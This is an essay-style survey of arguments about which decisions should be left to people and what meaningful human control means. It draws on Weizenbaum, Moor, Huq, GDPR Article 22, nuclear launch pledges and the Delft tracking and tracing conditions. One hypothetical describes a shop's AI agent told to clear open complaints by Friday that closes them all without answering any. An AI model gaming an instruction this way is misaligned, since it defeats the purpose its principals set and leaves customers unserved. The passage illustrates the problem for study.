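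Engineers can calculate a car's stopping distance, but nobody has a comparable formula for which emails an agent can send without doing irreversible damage. Supporters who want to use agents anyway set cruder limits, such as which accounts the agent can open, how much it can spend and whether it can reach the internet. These are easier to enforce because nobody has to judge each email. They will also block some harmless and useful actions, such as a shop's agent writing to a courier whose address is not on the approved list, but supporters think the shop should accept this.

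## The view that some decisions belong to people whatever the device can do

Supporters of the fourth view would keep some decisions for people even if a device could decide better. They care about the kind of decision much more than how the device works. They can accept an insulin pump that revises its own doses, yet object to a court using a pocket calculator to decide a prison sentence. Neither making the device more accurate nor limiting what it may do answers this objection.

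The value of some acts depends partly on who performs them. If software could predict every citizen's vote without error, a government could skip the election and get the same result, but most people would feel that it had taken something from them. An apology that somebody's phone composes and sends unprompted is not really that person's apology, however well it reads. Supporters think it also matters who makes some decisions about other people, such as taking a child from its parents or sending someone to prison.

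### Weizenbaum on therapists and judges

The best-known statement of the view is *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), by Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In the mid-1960s he had written ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning the user's sentences into questions. People's reactions shocked him. According to a University of St Andrews lecture slide titled *Joseph Weizenbaum*, people wanted private conversations with this very simple program, and therapists suggested automating therapy. The psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and his colleagues wrote in 1966 that a computer system could handle several hundred patients an hour.

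Weizenbaum's other main example was the judge. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, had asked what judges know that nobody could tell a computer, and thought the answer was "nothing". Weizenbaum called the question itself "a monstrous obscenity".

His argument depends on a distinction between deciding and choosing, which Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason* summarises. Deciding is a computation, so somebody could eventually program it. A thermostat, for example, decides when to turn on the heat. Choosing comes from judgement, which takes in emotions and other things that nobody can calculate, as when a good judge chooses a sentence.

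Weizenbaum objected to how a computer would reach a verdict, though he accepted that the verdict might sometimes be correct. He did not claim that AI was impossible, but he thought a computer's intelligence would always be alien to human concerns. People learn what loss or humiliation is by having a body, growing up and living among others, and a computer has no such history. Because nobody knew how to make computers wise, he wrote, "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom".

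He argued that people should avoid two kinds of computer application. The first puts a computer in a role, such as therapist, that calls for respect, understanding or love between people. The second has irreversible side effects that nobody can fully foresee. His example of the second was automatic speech recognition, which he feared would make it cheap for governments to listen to telephone calls.

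Weizenbaum also worried about what happens to people who treat every question as a technical one. A second University of St Andrews slide, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, recounts his story of scientists who wanted to stop the carpet bombing of Vietnam. They did not think a moral objection would be enough, so they proposed scattering landmines widely instead. A debate about sentencing software could go the same way if people argued only about its error rate and stopped asking whether the punishments were just.

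### Moor's tests of competence

The philosopher James Moor thought that Weizenbaum had treated a question of fact as already settled. In *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, Moor (1979) proposes judging a computer's competence by its record and the justifications it can offer. The record matters most where the standards are clear. A gambler who regularly picks winning horses does not need to explain how he does it. Where the standards are fuzzy, as in grading essays, people cannot simply count correct answers, so they have to examine the reasons given.

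Moor's example of a computer that could give reasons was MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on antibiotics. It had more than 200 rules and could explain why it needed a piece of information or how it had reached a conclusion. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found its recommendations acceptable in 75% of cases.

Sentencing has fuzzy standards, so Moor would examine a computer's reasons for its sentences. He could imagine those reasons ranging from detailed precedents to a superb theory of justice. He thought Weizenbaum had confused a lack of information with a lack of competence. A doctor from abroad may treat patients better than anyone in the patients' own community, and a computer that never catches an infection may likewise be very good at treating infections.

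Moor's second test has become less reliable since he proposed it. MYCIN's explanations listed rules the program had applied, but a language model can write a persuasive justification that has little to do with how it reached its answer. Human judges can rationalise too, but the test was supposed to reveal competence, which a persuasive justification alone does not show.

Moor also considered three maxims and found exceptions to each:

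- Computers should never make decisions that people want to make. But if a computer's medical decisions saved many more lives, that would outweigh the pleasure of deciding.
- Computers should never make decisions that people make more competently. But some work is so dangerous or tedious that it may be worth accepting slightly worse decisions to spare people from it.
- Computers should never make decisions that people cannot override. But if computers drove much more safely and accidents soared whenever people intervened, it might be better to prevent intervention.

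He argued that people, and never computers, should decide our basic goals and values and the priorities among them, because we have no further goals by which to judge a change in them. He thought this would still leave computers plenty to do, since people rarely revise their basic goals.

Moor's reservation may cover more than he supposed, because choosing an ordinary number often means setting a priority among values. Suppose a court's software estimates the probability *p* that a defendant will commit a serious crime if released before trial. Let *c* be the harm of detaining someone who would have committed no crime, and *h* the harm of releasing someone who does. Detention causes less expected harm than release when *ph* > (1 − *p*)*c*, or equivalently when *p* > *c* ÷ (*c* + *h*). If the court detains everyone above 20%, it treats one such crime as four times as bad as one needless detention.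 Under Moor's principle, people must choose that ratio, though a computer may then apply it to every defendant.

Weizenbaum's followers want more than this. They want a person to judge each defendant, and they need to show what that person adds.

### Dignity

Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, has examined the reasons for this view most thoroughly. His paper *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) concentrates on government decisions that give individuals benefits or impose burdens on them. Because people already shape nearly every automated system of this kind by designing it, Huq argues that a right to a human decision means something only if a person must exercise judgement after the machine has classified somebody. The comparisons of clinicians with formulas suggest that accuracy rarely justifies this requirement.

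A common argument is that letting a machine decide someone's fate violates their dignity by treating them as an item to process. Huq replies that the word "dignity" is too vague to support this argument by itself, and cites a survey that found US Supreme Court justices using it in five senses. A human decision can also be humiliating. A claimant may have to reveal private failings to a powerful stranger who is in a hurry or dislikes her. Someone who needs help with incontinence, for example, might well prefer an online form.

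Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, object to arguments that start from human flaws. They say that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. This is plausible for a murder trial, but less so for an official who has to get through forty housing files in a morning.

The argument from dignity is more convincing for punishment than for benefits. In 1965 the philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that punishment, unlike a mere penalty such as a parking ticket, expresses condemnation. If he was right, a criminal sentence needs someone to do the condemning, and a device that picks the appropriate number of years does only part of what sentencing requires. A housing allowance does not express condemnation, so a claimant loses less when software calculates it.

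### Mercy and discretion

A person can also decline to apply a rule when the result would be cruel. Huq answers that mercy is a favour nobody can claim as a right, and that it has become rare even in criminal justice. Supporters can reply that people still have an interest in someone being able to show them mercy. For example, abolishing pardons would take something from prisoners, even though none of them is entitled to a pardon.

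Discretion has a mixed record, however. The American federal sentencing guidelines work much like a simple formula, based largely on the offence and the offender's criminal history. Judges had to follow them until 2005, when the Supreme Court made them advisory. Huq cites studies showing that differences between judges then grew sharply, almost doubling in some places, so a defendant's chance of leniency depended more on which judge heard the case. The studies also showed that, by some measures, racial disparities grew. Huq concedes that judges may have been responding to relevant facts that the guidelines left out, but he doubts it.

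Programming a device to be lenient in listed circumstances would make treatment more equal, but the list would be another rule, open to Hart's objection that nobody can foresee every case.

### Being heard

Huq takes his hardest case from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, was refused federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake was discovered only when one conscientious person looked into it.

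Huq points out that if people like Taylor can put their case to a human being, as it seems obvious they should, others will appeal too, including some who were correctly refused, and the reviewer will not always be able to tell the difference. Suppose software refuses 1,000 applicants, 100 of them wrongly. Sixty of those 100 appeal, and so do 200 of the other 900. The table shows what happens if the reviewer judges 80% or 75% of the appeals correctly.

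| Reviewer's accuracy | Wrongful refusals put right | Correct refusals overturned | Mistakes remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 80% | 48 | 40 | 92 |
| 75% | 45 | 50 | 105 |

A slightly less accurate reviewer thus turns a small improvement into a small loss. But every mistake counts equally in the table. If leaving a family without a home is twice as bad as housing one that does not qualify, review is worthwhile even at 75%. Huq warns against ignoring the second kind of mistake, because the money might have gone to someone in greater need.

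He would rather audit the whole system and correct its data, which would also help people who never appeal. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, want individuals to have a right to challenge decisions in addition to such general regulation. The two approaches complement each other, since a run of successful appeals may show auditors where to look.

A hearing can also take place without a person really deciding the case. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) discusses a plan in Nevada for disputes over unemployment benefit. Software would read the hearing transcript and the evidence, then recommend whether to approve, deny or modify the claim. A human referee would review the recommendation and either sign it or revise it, and the department would investigate the discrepancy if the referee revised it. The aim was to cut the time for a ruling from three hours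 to five minutes. The claimant would still have a hearing and a human signature, but the extra work and the investigation would give the referee a strong reason to sign even when they disagreed.

### Someone who bears the decision

The remaining argument is that a person should make the gravest decisions and have to live with them. Moor agreed that a computer may cause an outcome without being morally or legally responsible for it. He concluded that people must keep asking how competent the computer is and why it should decide in a particular situation. In *When Should Machines Make Decisions?* (Conn, 2017), the psychologist Joshua Greene argues that responsibility creates a similar requirement, that a person either make each decision or specifically delegate it to the machine.

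A minister could satisfy Greene's requirement by approving a sentencing program once and never reading about any defendant. Supporters of the fourth view think that makes the requirement too easy to meet. A judge who has to face the defendant may hesitate, and the defendant's family will know whom to address. People make the same argument about autonomous weapons.

People often try to avoid this burden even when no computer is involved. When Utah executed Ronnie Lee Gardner by firing squad in 2010, one of the five rifles held a blank, so that no marksman could be certain he had fired a fatal shot. A rule that reserves a decision for people cannot make the person who signs off on it feel that burden.

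Huq concludes that none of the usual grounds supports a general right to a human decision, and proposes instead a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". His argument is strongest for frequent decisions with plenty of past data, such as bail and welfare, which he also thinks machines can plausibly make. He admits that he has no complete answer to those who believe a state is legitimate only if people take part personally in its legal processes. His critique is therefore compatible with reserving a short list of decisions for people, if supporters can defend each one.

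### How people react to machines making moral decisions

Many people share Weizenbaum's unease. In *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, Bigman and Gray (2018) ran nine studies with participants recruited online, nearly all from the United States and Canada. In a typical study, about 240 people read that a life-or-death decision would be made by either a human or a machine, assigned at random, and rated how acceptable that was from 1 to 5.

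| Decision | Outcome in the story | Human decides | Machine decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous moments in driving | Not stated | 4.33 | 2.80 |
| Parole | Not stated | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Risky surgery on a child | Child dies | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| Missile strike on a terrorist | Terrorist survives, four children die | 2.97 | 1.69 |
| Risky surgery on a child | Child recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 |

The machine scored lower even when its decision turned out well, so people were not simply expecting bad results. Participants also thought it less able to think and much less able to feel, and these beliefs statistically accounted for much of the difference in acceptability. In the stories with bad outcomes, the researchers had told people that the machine lacked compassion. When they repeated the missile study without this statement, the machine still scored lower, at 1.65 against 2.77.

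Bigman and Gray also tried to reduce the aversion. Giving the machine an expressive voice and having it claim to have emotions made no significant difference. Most people preferred the machine as an adviser. Of 100 people, 64 wanted a doctor to decide with its advice, 32 wanted the doctor alone, and 4 wanted the machine to decide. The machine's expertise had a large effect, but only when people could compare it with the doctor's. When both had a 75% success rate, 7% of participants chose the machine, and when the machine's rate was 95%, 72% did. People who each read about only one decision-maker still rated the 95% machine slightly below the 75% doctor.

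Later research found that acceptance of automation varies with the task. For a 2025 working paper, Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School surveyed Americans about 940 occupations. They distinguished objections to performance, which fade as technology improves, from objections of principle, which persist, in a passage reprinted in Market Design's blog post *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026). The 2,357 respondents accepted automation for about 30% of occupations, and for 58% if AI were better and cheaper than people, according to *Where does the limit of our consent to automation lie?* from Poznań University of Economics and Business. About 12% of occupations remained off limits on principle, including the clergy and therapy, which Weizenbaum also wanted left to people.

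*Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials* (2025) found no general aversion to AI in two pre-registered experiments in which a human judge and an AI disagreed. Its authors suggest that people may value a machine's apparent objectivity in criminal cases. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) tested 2,658 people with games about dividing money. Participants accepted a language model's right to reject an offer on someone's behalf, but disliked a model making an unfair offer that nobody could refuse.

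These findings do not show whether people are right to object. The preference for the doctor in Bigman and Gray's work largely depended on whether participants saw two success rates or one, and a moral principle should not depend on that. Participants may also have been reacting to unfamiliarity. In a 1969 poll, most Americans thought that "test-tube babies" were against God's will, but by 1978, the year of the first such birth, more than half said they would use the technique if they could not otherwise have a child. Bigman and Gray tested only decisions with moral stakes, so even the link between the objection and morality is uncertain.

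Firm opinions are weak evidence for this view. Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes researchers who found that most American opponents of AI would not change their minds even if it proved safe and beneficial. This shows that they object on principle, but not that the principle is sound. Under pressure from residents, Flint, Michigan, dropped a program that was very good at locating lead pipes. According to Huq, people found far fewer when they made the decisions instead.

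Public feeling still matters to governments, because people may refuse to cooperate with a system they detest. In an article on how lawmakers justify new human rights, Shany (2023) lists broad political support alongside moral claims and an analysis of the problem.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA score

European law already reserves some decisions for people. Two years after Weizenbaum's book, France barred courts from basing a judgement of someone's behaviour on automated profiling. EU law later adopted the idea, which is now in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in application since May 2018. The article gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree.

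There are three exceptions. An organisation may automate such a decision if a contract makes this necessary, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

Whether Article 22 applies depends on the kind of decision, much as the fourth view recommends. It covers a lender that uses a neural network, and also one that automatically refuses anyone whose debts exceed 40% of income, even though that rule fits in one spreadsheet cell. It might well have covered Robodebt's division by 26 too, if the scheme had been European. It does not cover a learning thermostat, because heating a room has no legal or similarly serious effect on anyone.

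The Court of Justice of the European Union settled much of what counts as a decision on 7 December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving SCHUFA's assessment of her. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated her score, it explained the method in general terms but withheld the details as a trade secret. SCHUFA also argued that it had made no decision, since it only supplied a number and the lender chose how to use it.

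The court disagreed, holding that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse. The judges reasoned that people would lose their protection if only the bank's final step counted, because the bank typically doesn't know how the agency calculated the score. They also read Article 22 as a general prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it.

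The ruling makes it harder to escape Article 22 by adding a clerk who passes on the computer's answer. It does not define how strongly someone has to rely on a score for the article to apply, and Tech Policy Press' *Human in the loop systems are no panacea for AI accountability* complains that there is no guidance on how to judge the quality of a human review. Wisconsin's Supreme Court set a similar limit in 2016, when it held that a risk score may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can safely live in the community under supervision.

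Support for such rules is weakening. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows fully automated decisions more widely than the GDPR does, with tighter conditions for sensitive information such as health data. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting firms automate decisions needed for a contract even where a person could make them. In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adams-Prassl (2026) concludes that the right has failed at everything from ensuring accuracy to protecting dignity. He would involve people before and after automated decisions, and in overseeing the whole system, rather than insist on a person within each decision.

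### Nuclear launch

Governments have promised human control most clearly for nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States said it would keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to use them. Britain and France joined it in a similar statement that year. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The next month Congress declared it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires positive human actions.

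Russia had made no comparable public promise by then. It inherited Perimeter, a Soviet system often called the "dead hand". Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist whom Conn interviewed, counts it among the cases in which people have already surrendered control to machines. According to published accounts, however, Soviet planners rejected a fully automatic system. In the one they built, sensors look for nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with the leadership, but officers in a bunker make the final decision to launch.

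The promises are political statements and national policy, not a treaty, and other states cannot easily verify them. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, but most nuclear-armed states did not vote for it.

People can support these promises without accepting the fourth view. Nobody has a record of real nuclear attacks on which to train or test a launch system, so such a system could not pass Moor's test, which judges competence by record. A single mistake could also kill millions. Someone who cares only about outcomes therefore has ample reason to keep the decision with people.

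The wording matters as much here as it did for SCHUFA, because a president might have only minutes to respond to a warning and would have to draw strongly on the warning system's report. The Lima statement covers the decision to use the weapons, while the American policy of 2022 also covers actions critical to informing that decision. The American policy therefore leaves less room for software to settle the matter before a person is asked.

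## The view that control means answering to people's reasons

Supporters of the fifth view care more about whether a device responds to people's reasons than about who wrote its rule or whether the rule changes in use. They don't insist that a person be involved at the moment of decision, because someone with five minutes to approve a machine's recommendation may have very little control over the result, while an engineer who finished work on the machine years ago may still have a good deal.

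Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), two philosophers at Delft University of Technology, gave the view its best-known form in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They tried to work out what "meaningful human control", a phrase from the debate on autonomous weapons, should mean.

### Guidance control

The view began with a theory about ordinary human actions. In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza argued that people are responsible for an action if they have "guidance control" over it. Guidance control has two parts.

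The process that leads to the action must be moderately responsive to reasons, meaning that it leads the person to recognise the relevant reasons in many circumstances and to act on them in at least some. Someone with severe agoraphobia may see a stranger collapse in the street, know that she ought to help, and still be unable to leave the house. Her fear does not respond to reasons, so she is not to blame for staying indoors.

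The process that leads to an action must also be the person's own. People make it their own by seeing that their choices affect the world and that others may judge them for those choices. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin cannot blame the coin, but a victim of brainwashing may disown the process that led them to act.

Fischer and Ravizza were thinking mainly of processes inside one person's head, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a device as part of the process through which people act. Responsibility then depends on how well the whole process, including the machine, responds to reasons, because Fischer and Ravizza's theory does not require a special human power to escape the chain of causes. If it did, handing a decision to a machine might remove responsibility for it.

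### Tracking and tracing

This leads to two conditions, both of which a system must meet:

- Tracking: the system must "demonstrably and verifiably be responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances". It must also respond to the facts that bear on those reasons, however much software lies between the people and the result.
- Tracing: at least one person who helps to design or use the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must be in a position to understand that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects.

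The idea of tracking comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose a tennis fan turns on the television, sees Federer win the final and concludes that he is this year's champion. But rain has stopped play, and the broadcaster is showing last year's final. Federer later wins this year's final too. The fan's belief is true and reasonable, but he would have believed the same thing if Federer had lost, so on Nozick's theory he does not know it.

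A machine can be right in the same unreliable way. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that told wolves from huskies by looking for snow, because most of the wolves in its training photographs stood in snow. Suppose somebody tests such a program on 50 wolves, 45 of them in snow, and 50 huskies, 45 of them on grass. It gets 90 right. If the tester then swaps the backgrounds, the program changes all 100 answers and gets only 10 right. If the tester instead keeps the original backgrounds and swaps the animals, the program changes none of its answers. It was 90% accurate in the first test without tracking the animals. MCAS had a similar fault, since it responded to a sensor reading even when the reading had nothing to do with the angle of the wing.

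Tracing extends an idea that philosophers already use for people. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but responsibility traces back to the earlier decision to drink and drive. With a device, responsibility may trace back to someone else, such as a designer or an inspector.

### A kettle, an uninformed visitor and a pump

An ordinary kettle meets both conditions with nobody watching it. Its user wants boiling water without starting a fire, and the kettle heats the water until it boils, then stops. A user who no longer wants tea can switch it off sooner. The engineers know how the steam switch works and when it fails, and they can expect people to blame them if it does.

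A kettle like the one KitchenAid warns about boils dry at high altitude unless somebody turns it off. If a user who has read the instructions waits beside it in a cabin at 3,000 metres and switches it off when the water boils, the kettle and the user together respond to boiling, although the kettle alone does not. The conditions apply to the two together. If a visitor who has never heard of such a kettle switches the same one on and goes for a walk, nothing responds when the water boils. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give a comparable example of a cockpit gauge that always shows 10% more fuel than there is. The gauge tracks the fuel for a crew who know about the error, but not for a new crew who haven't been told.

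It is less clear whether tracing also fails. The visitor accepts responsibility for the kettle without understanding it, while the maker understands it but may think a printed warning has passed responsibility to the user. The two philosophers count a similar split as a failure of tracing, when programmers know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility to commanders who overestimate it. But the kettle's maker was arguably still in a position to realise that people would hold it responsible, and the wording of the tracing condition requires only that.

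A pump that learns its user's insulin needs can do better than one that doesn't. Suppose an infection raises those needs by half. The sensor shows blood sugar rising, and the learning pump gives more insulin and revises its estimates. A simpler pump keeps giving the dose that a doctor scheduled last spring. Both pumps are meant to keep blood sugar in a safe range, but only the learning pump responds to the change. Its makers need not predict each dose to satisfy tracing, provided that they understand how it learns, what it may do as a result, and that they will have to answer for it. But if the insulin tube comes loose, the pump can raise the dose without any insulin reaching the body. The system then responds properly only if the user knows to check the tube.

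| Case | Does the system respond to the reasons and facts? | Does one person understand both the device and their responsibility? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary kettle | Yes | Yes, an engineer |
| Kettle that needs turning off, informed user | Yes, through the user | Yes, the user |
| Same kettle, uninformed visitor | No | Doubtful |
| Pump on an old timetable | Not once needs change | Possibly, the doctor |
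| Pump that learns | Yes, while insulin reaches the body | Yes, if its makers understand how it learns |

A fixed device can therefore fail and an adaptive one can pass, which is the view's main claim. This claim is modest because learning may still make both conditions harder to meet. The X-15's self-adjusting controller would probably have passed too, until electrical noise disrupted it on its last flight. Judgments about tracking can be wrong if people haven't considered a wide enough range of circumstances.

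### Cars that either a person or software can drive

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, developed the tracking condition for such cars. They started from John Michon's division of driving into three levels, which is well known in traffic psychology: planning the journey, choosing manoeuvres such as overtaking, and operating the steering and brakes. If control at any level counts, a passenger who has only typed in a destination still has some. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio think this standard demands too little, because the passenger may not understand what the car does to get there.

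They also think that looking only at the driver misses other people who share control. Road signs and traffic laws reflect the intentions of the people who made them, so a car that responds to them is responding to human reasons. People, taken together, could therefore gain control even as software did more of the driving. Even a car that cannot deal safely with cyclists might remain under control if road designers gave it a separate lane, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven had suggested.

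Mecacci and Santoni de Sio place these reasons on a scale according to how closely they influence what the car does. A driver's intention to steer right is very close. Her intention to leave the motorway, her plan to get home, and her wish to be rested for work are further away. A white paper from SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, puts legislation at the distant end. Its example of something closer to the vehicle's actions is an update that makes a vehicle extra cautious, with a low top speed and larger gaps to other vehicles.

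The scale is useful for AI agents too. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a system can track the near reasons perfectly and still fail to track the distant ones. For example, a shop might tell an agent to clear its list of open complaints by Friday, and the agent might close them all without answering any. The agent would have followed the instruction exactly but failed to serve the shop's reason for giving it, which was to satisfy customers.

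### Four properties to design for

Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, tried to make the two conditions usable for engineers. One of their examples is hiring software that scores applicants' facial expressions, choice of words and tone of voice as they record answers to set questions. Its developers trained it on interviews with current employees and those employees' performance ratings. The employer sets a pass mark, but neither the employer nor the applicants receive an explanation of the scores.

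The researchers propose four properties:

1. The designers state where the system ought to operate, as well as where it can, and keep it within those bounds. A hammer can injure someone, but that is not an acceptable use of it.
2. The people and the system have compatible pictures of the task and of each other. A car is dangerous if its driver believes the software is in charge while the software treats the driver as in charge. In hiring, the applicant, the employer and the program may each mean something different by "creativity".
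3. Nobody has more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability. A driver whom the car alerts at the last second still has the authority to steer, but may no longer have the ability.
4. Explicit links connect the system's actions to people's decisions. Those who make morally important decisions about the system know at the time that they are responsible, and others can later find the decisions that led to any outcome.

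The hiring program does badly on the second and fourth. Neither the employer nor the rejected applicant can tell whether a low score reflects a lack of creativity or a nervous voice. These failures would remain even if the program were frozen before its release.

For the first property, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues suggest borrowing methods such as geofencing, which keeps a vehicle inside a mapped area. These are enforced limits of the kind the third view recommends. The researchers concede that moral bounds are harder to enforce because people disagree about them and cannot put numbers on them. They also acknowledge that their fourth property may demand more than the original tracing condition. They think a system that completely lacks any one of the four properties is not under meaningful human control, and that a system with all four may still not be.

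More recent work has applied the two conditions to other fields. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) adapts them to research that relies on machine learning. There, tracing means understanding a system's behaviour by the standards of the relevant scientific discipline. Driving is still a common test case, and is the subject of Suryana's Delft thesis, *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles* (2026).

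Not everyone uses the phrase in the Delft sense. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, report that it has no universally accepted definition. They would let AI decide routine matters alone, require human supervision where the risk is moderate, and leave the final decision to people where the risk is high, as with surgical robots. An insulin pump that doses by itself would presumably fall into the high-risk group, because insulin can kill, so it could break Liu and Xu's rule even if it passed the Delft test.

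### When people's reasons conflict

The tracking condition requires the reasons to be human and relevant, but it doesn't specify whose they must be. The Robodebt software, for example, tracked the officials' purpose of recovering money fairly well, but it failed to track the claimants' reasons, because it took no account of the fact that many of them had earned nothing in the fortnights in question.

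Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that choosing the relevant reasons is a moral judgement, which people have to make for each kind of system. They think driverless cars should obey all the traffic laws and some unwritten conventions, but possibly not an individual driver's interpretation of the rules. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio worry that a vague idea of relevance could lead to arbitrary design choices, and hope their scale will help. But a reason can be close to an action without being important. A driver's wish to brake late is closer to the braking than a town's policy of protecting pedestrians is, and somebody still has to decide which should prevail.

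Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues recommend interviews and workshops to identify the relevant reasons, followed by a clear statement of what the designers chose. A pedestrian who objects to the choice can then find out what it was, though this will not settle every disagreement.

People may also be mistaken about their own reasons. Suppose a woman misjudges her lunch and wants six units of insulin when she needs three. Philosophers would say that her belief about how much she needs, together with her wish to stay well, is a motivating reason to take six. The fact that she needs three is a normative reason to take three. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, argues that systems should track normative reasons. He says Fischer and Ravizza's theory would make little sense otherwise, because even a drug addict acts on motivating reasons. The addict lacks control because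 he cannot respond to the good reasons for stopping.

If Veluwenkamp is right, a pump that prevents the woman from entering her own dose may be under better human control than one that delivers whatever dose she enters, though she might reply that she is no longer the one in control.

His argument is also a problem for anyone who uses tracking to work out who is responsible. On some moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, a reason for one person is a reason for everybody. If driving slowly past a school prevents harm, then the driver, the programmer and the mayor all have that reason, so a car's response to it doesn't show which of them is responsible. Veluwenkamp sees three ways to respond. Defenders could reject such theories, but many people hold them. They could return to motivating reasons, but would then lose the support of Fischer and Ravizza's theory. Or they could use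 tracking only to judge whether a system responds to the right things, and rely on tracing alone to find who is responsible. He prefers the third option, which seems to give up the least.

### How anyone could measure tracking

The wolf and husky test suggests changing one reason or fact, keeping everything else the same, and seeing whether the system's behaviour changes as it should. This is fairly easy with photographs because everyone agrees on the right answer. With cars, people often disagree about what the system should do, and nobody can list every situation. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people may have to set a reasonable threshold for each purpose.

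Some researchers have relied on what drivers report. *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception* (2024), a case study of Tesla users, illustrates the test with a driver who wants a smooth lane change. The car has to change lanes in a way that the driver considers smooth. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), the researchers interviewed 103 users. The 2026 paper suggests similar interviews about agents that prepare changes to live software, asking, for example, when people believe a human has to approve a change. It notes that there is not yet strong evidence for its advice on matching responsibility to control.

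Asking drivers for their opinions captures only the drivers' reasons, not those of other road users such as cyclists. A driver may also feel in control of a car that is about to fail. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) therefore combines questionnaires with measurements of drivers' behaviour to see how the two are related. This can reveal misplaced confidence, but not how much control is enough. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues also leave that question open, and expect the answer to depend on the setting.

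### Control and good behaviour

A system can be under meaningful human control and still do great harm. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a commander who knows that her weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it anyway to gain an advantage. They say that this meets both conditions for control, because the weapon responds to her reasons and its acts trace back to her. The attack is a deliberate crime for which she is to blame. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues likewise treat control as one of several requirements, which also include the protection of human rights.

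The example is hard to reconcile with the wording of the tracking condition. If the relevant reasons include the laws of war, the weapon should fail the condition because it does not respond to them. But if only the commander's aims are relevant, almost any tool that does what its user intends will satisfy the condition. Veluwenkamp's reading makes the difficulty worse, since the commander had no good reason for the attack.

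Defenders can answer with Fischer and Ravizza's view that people can control their bad actions as well as their good ones. On their view, a thief who would have stopped for a strong enough reason is responsible for the theft. Similarly, the commander and her weapon can count as responsive if she would have called off the attack in other circumstances. This separates control from good behaviour but makes the test lenient. The officials who ran Robodebt could have stopped it at any time, and eventually did, so on this reading the scheme may have been under meaningful human control for all four years.

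## Whether a device that measures and acts also decides

All five views are stated in terms of leaving decisions to devices, but people disagree about whether a device decides anything. A thermostat selects an action based on a measurement, which is all engineers usually mean by deciding. If that is all deciding is, people have delegated decisions for as long as they have had thermostats, and using an AI agent extends an old practice. If deciding takes something more, there may be a point at which a device stops carrying out a person's decision and starts making its own. Anyone who wants to keep certain decisions for people would want to know where that point is.

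Some philosophers and computer scientists think a thermostat decides in a very small way, and that cleverer devices differ from it only in degree. Others see a difference in kind between a device that follows a rule set by a person and one whose experience shaped its rule. A third group thinks no machine decides, because machines only carry out their makers' intentions.

### A thermostat with three beliefs

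John McCarthy, who thought a computer could be told anything a judge knows, also ascribed beliefs to thermostats. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), he considered one that turns the heat on when the room is a degree too cold, turns it off when the room is a degree too warm, and otherwise does nothing. He ascribed to it three possible beliefs (the room is too cold, too hot, or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. He ascribed to it no beliefs about the weather or about its own beliefs.

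McCarthy admitted that nobody needs to ascribe beliefs to a thermostat to understand it. He chose the example because it is simple enough to show exactly what ascribing beliefs means. When a program is complicated and nobody can fully observe its inner state, ascribing beliefs and wants to it may be the only practical way to predict what it will do.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of predicting the intentional stance. Someone playing against a chess computer could in theory predict its moves from the voltages in its circuits, or from its program. In practice, the player assumes the computer wants to win and works out which move would serve it best. For Dennett, a system has beliefs if people can reliably predict its behaviour in this way, and no fact about its internal workings could show the beliefs are unreal.

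Dennett also explained how a thermostat could gradually become more sophisticated. The ordinary kind isn't tied to heat in particular, since the same switch would keep a water tank full if it were connected to a float and a valve. Engineers could let it detect whether the people in the room are shivering, and then let it check the price of fuel and order more. With each addition, fewer other arrangements would fit what it does, and it would become more natural to say that it has beliefs about this particular house, but Dennett found no step at which real beliefs begin.

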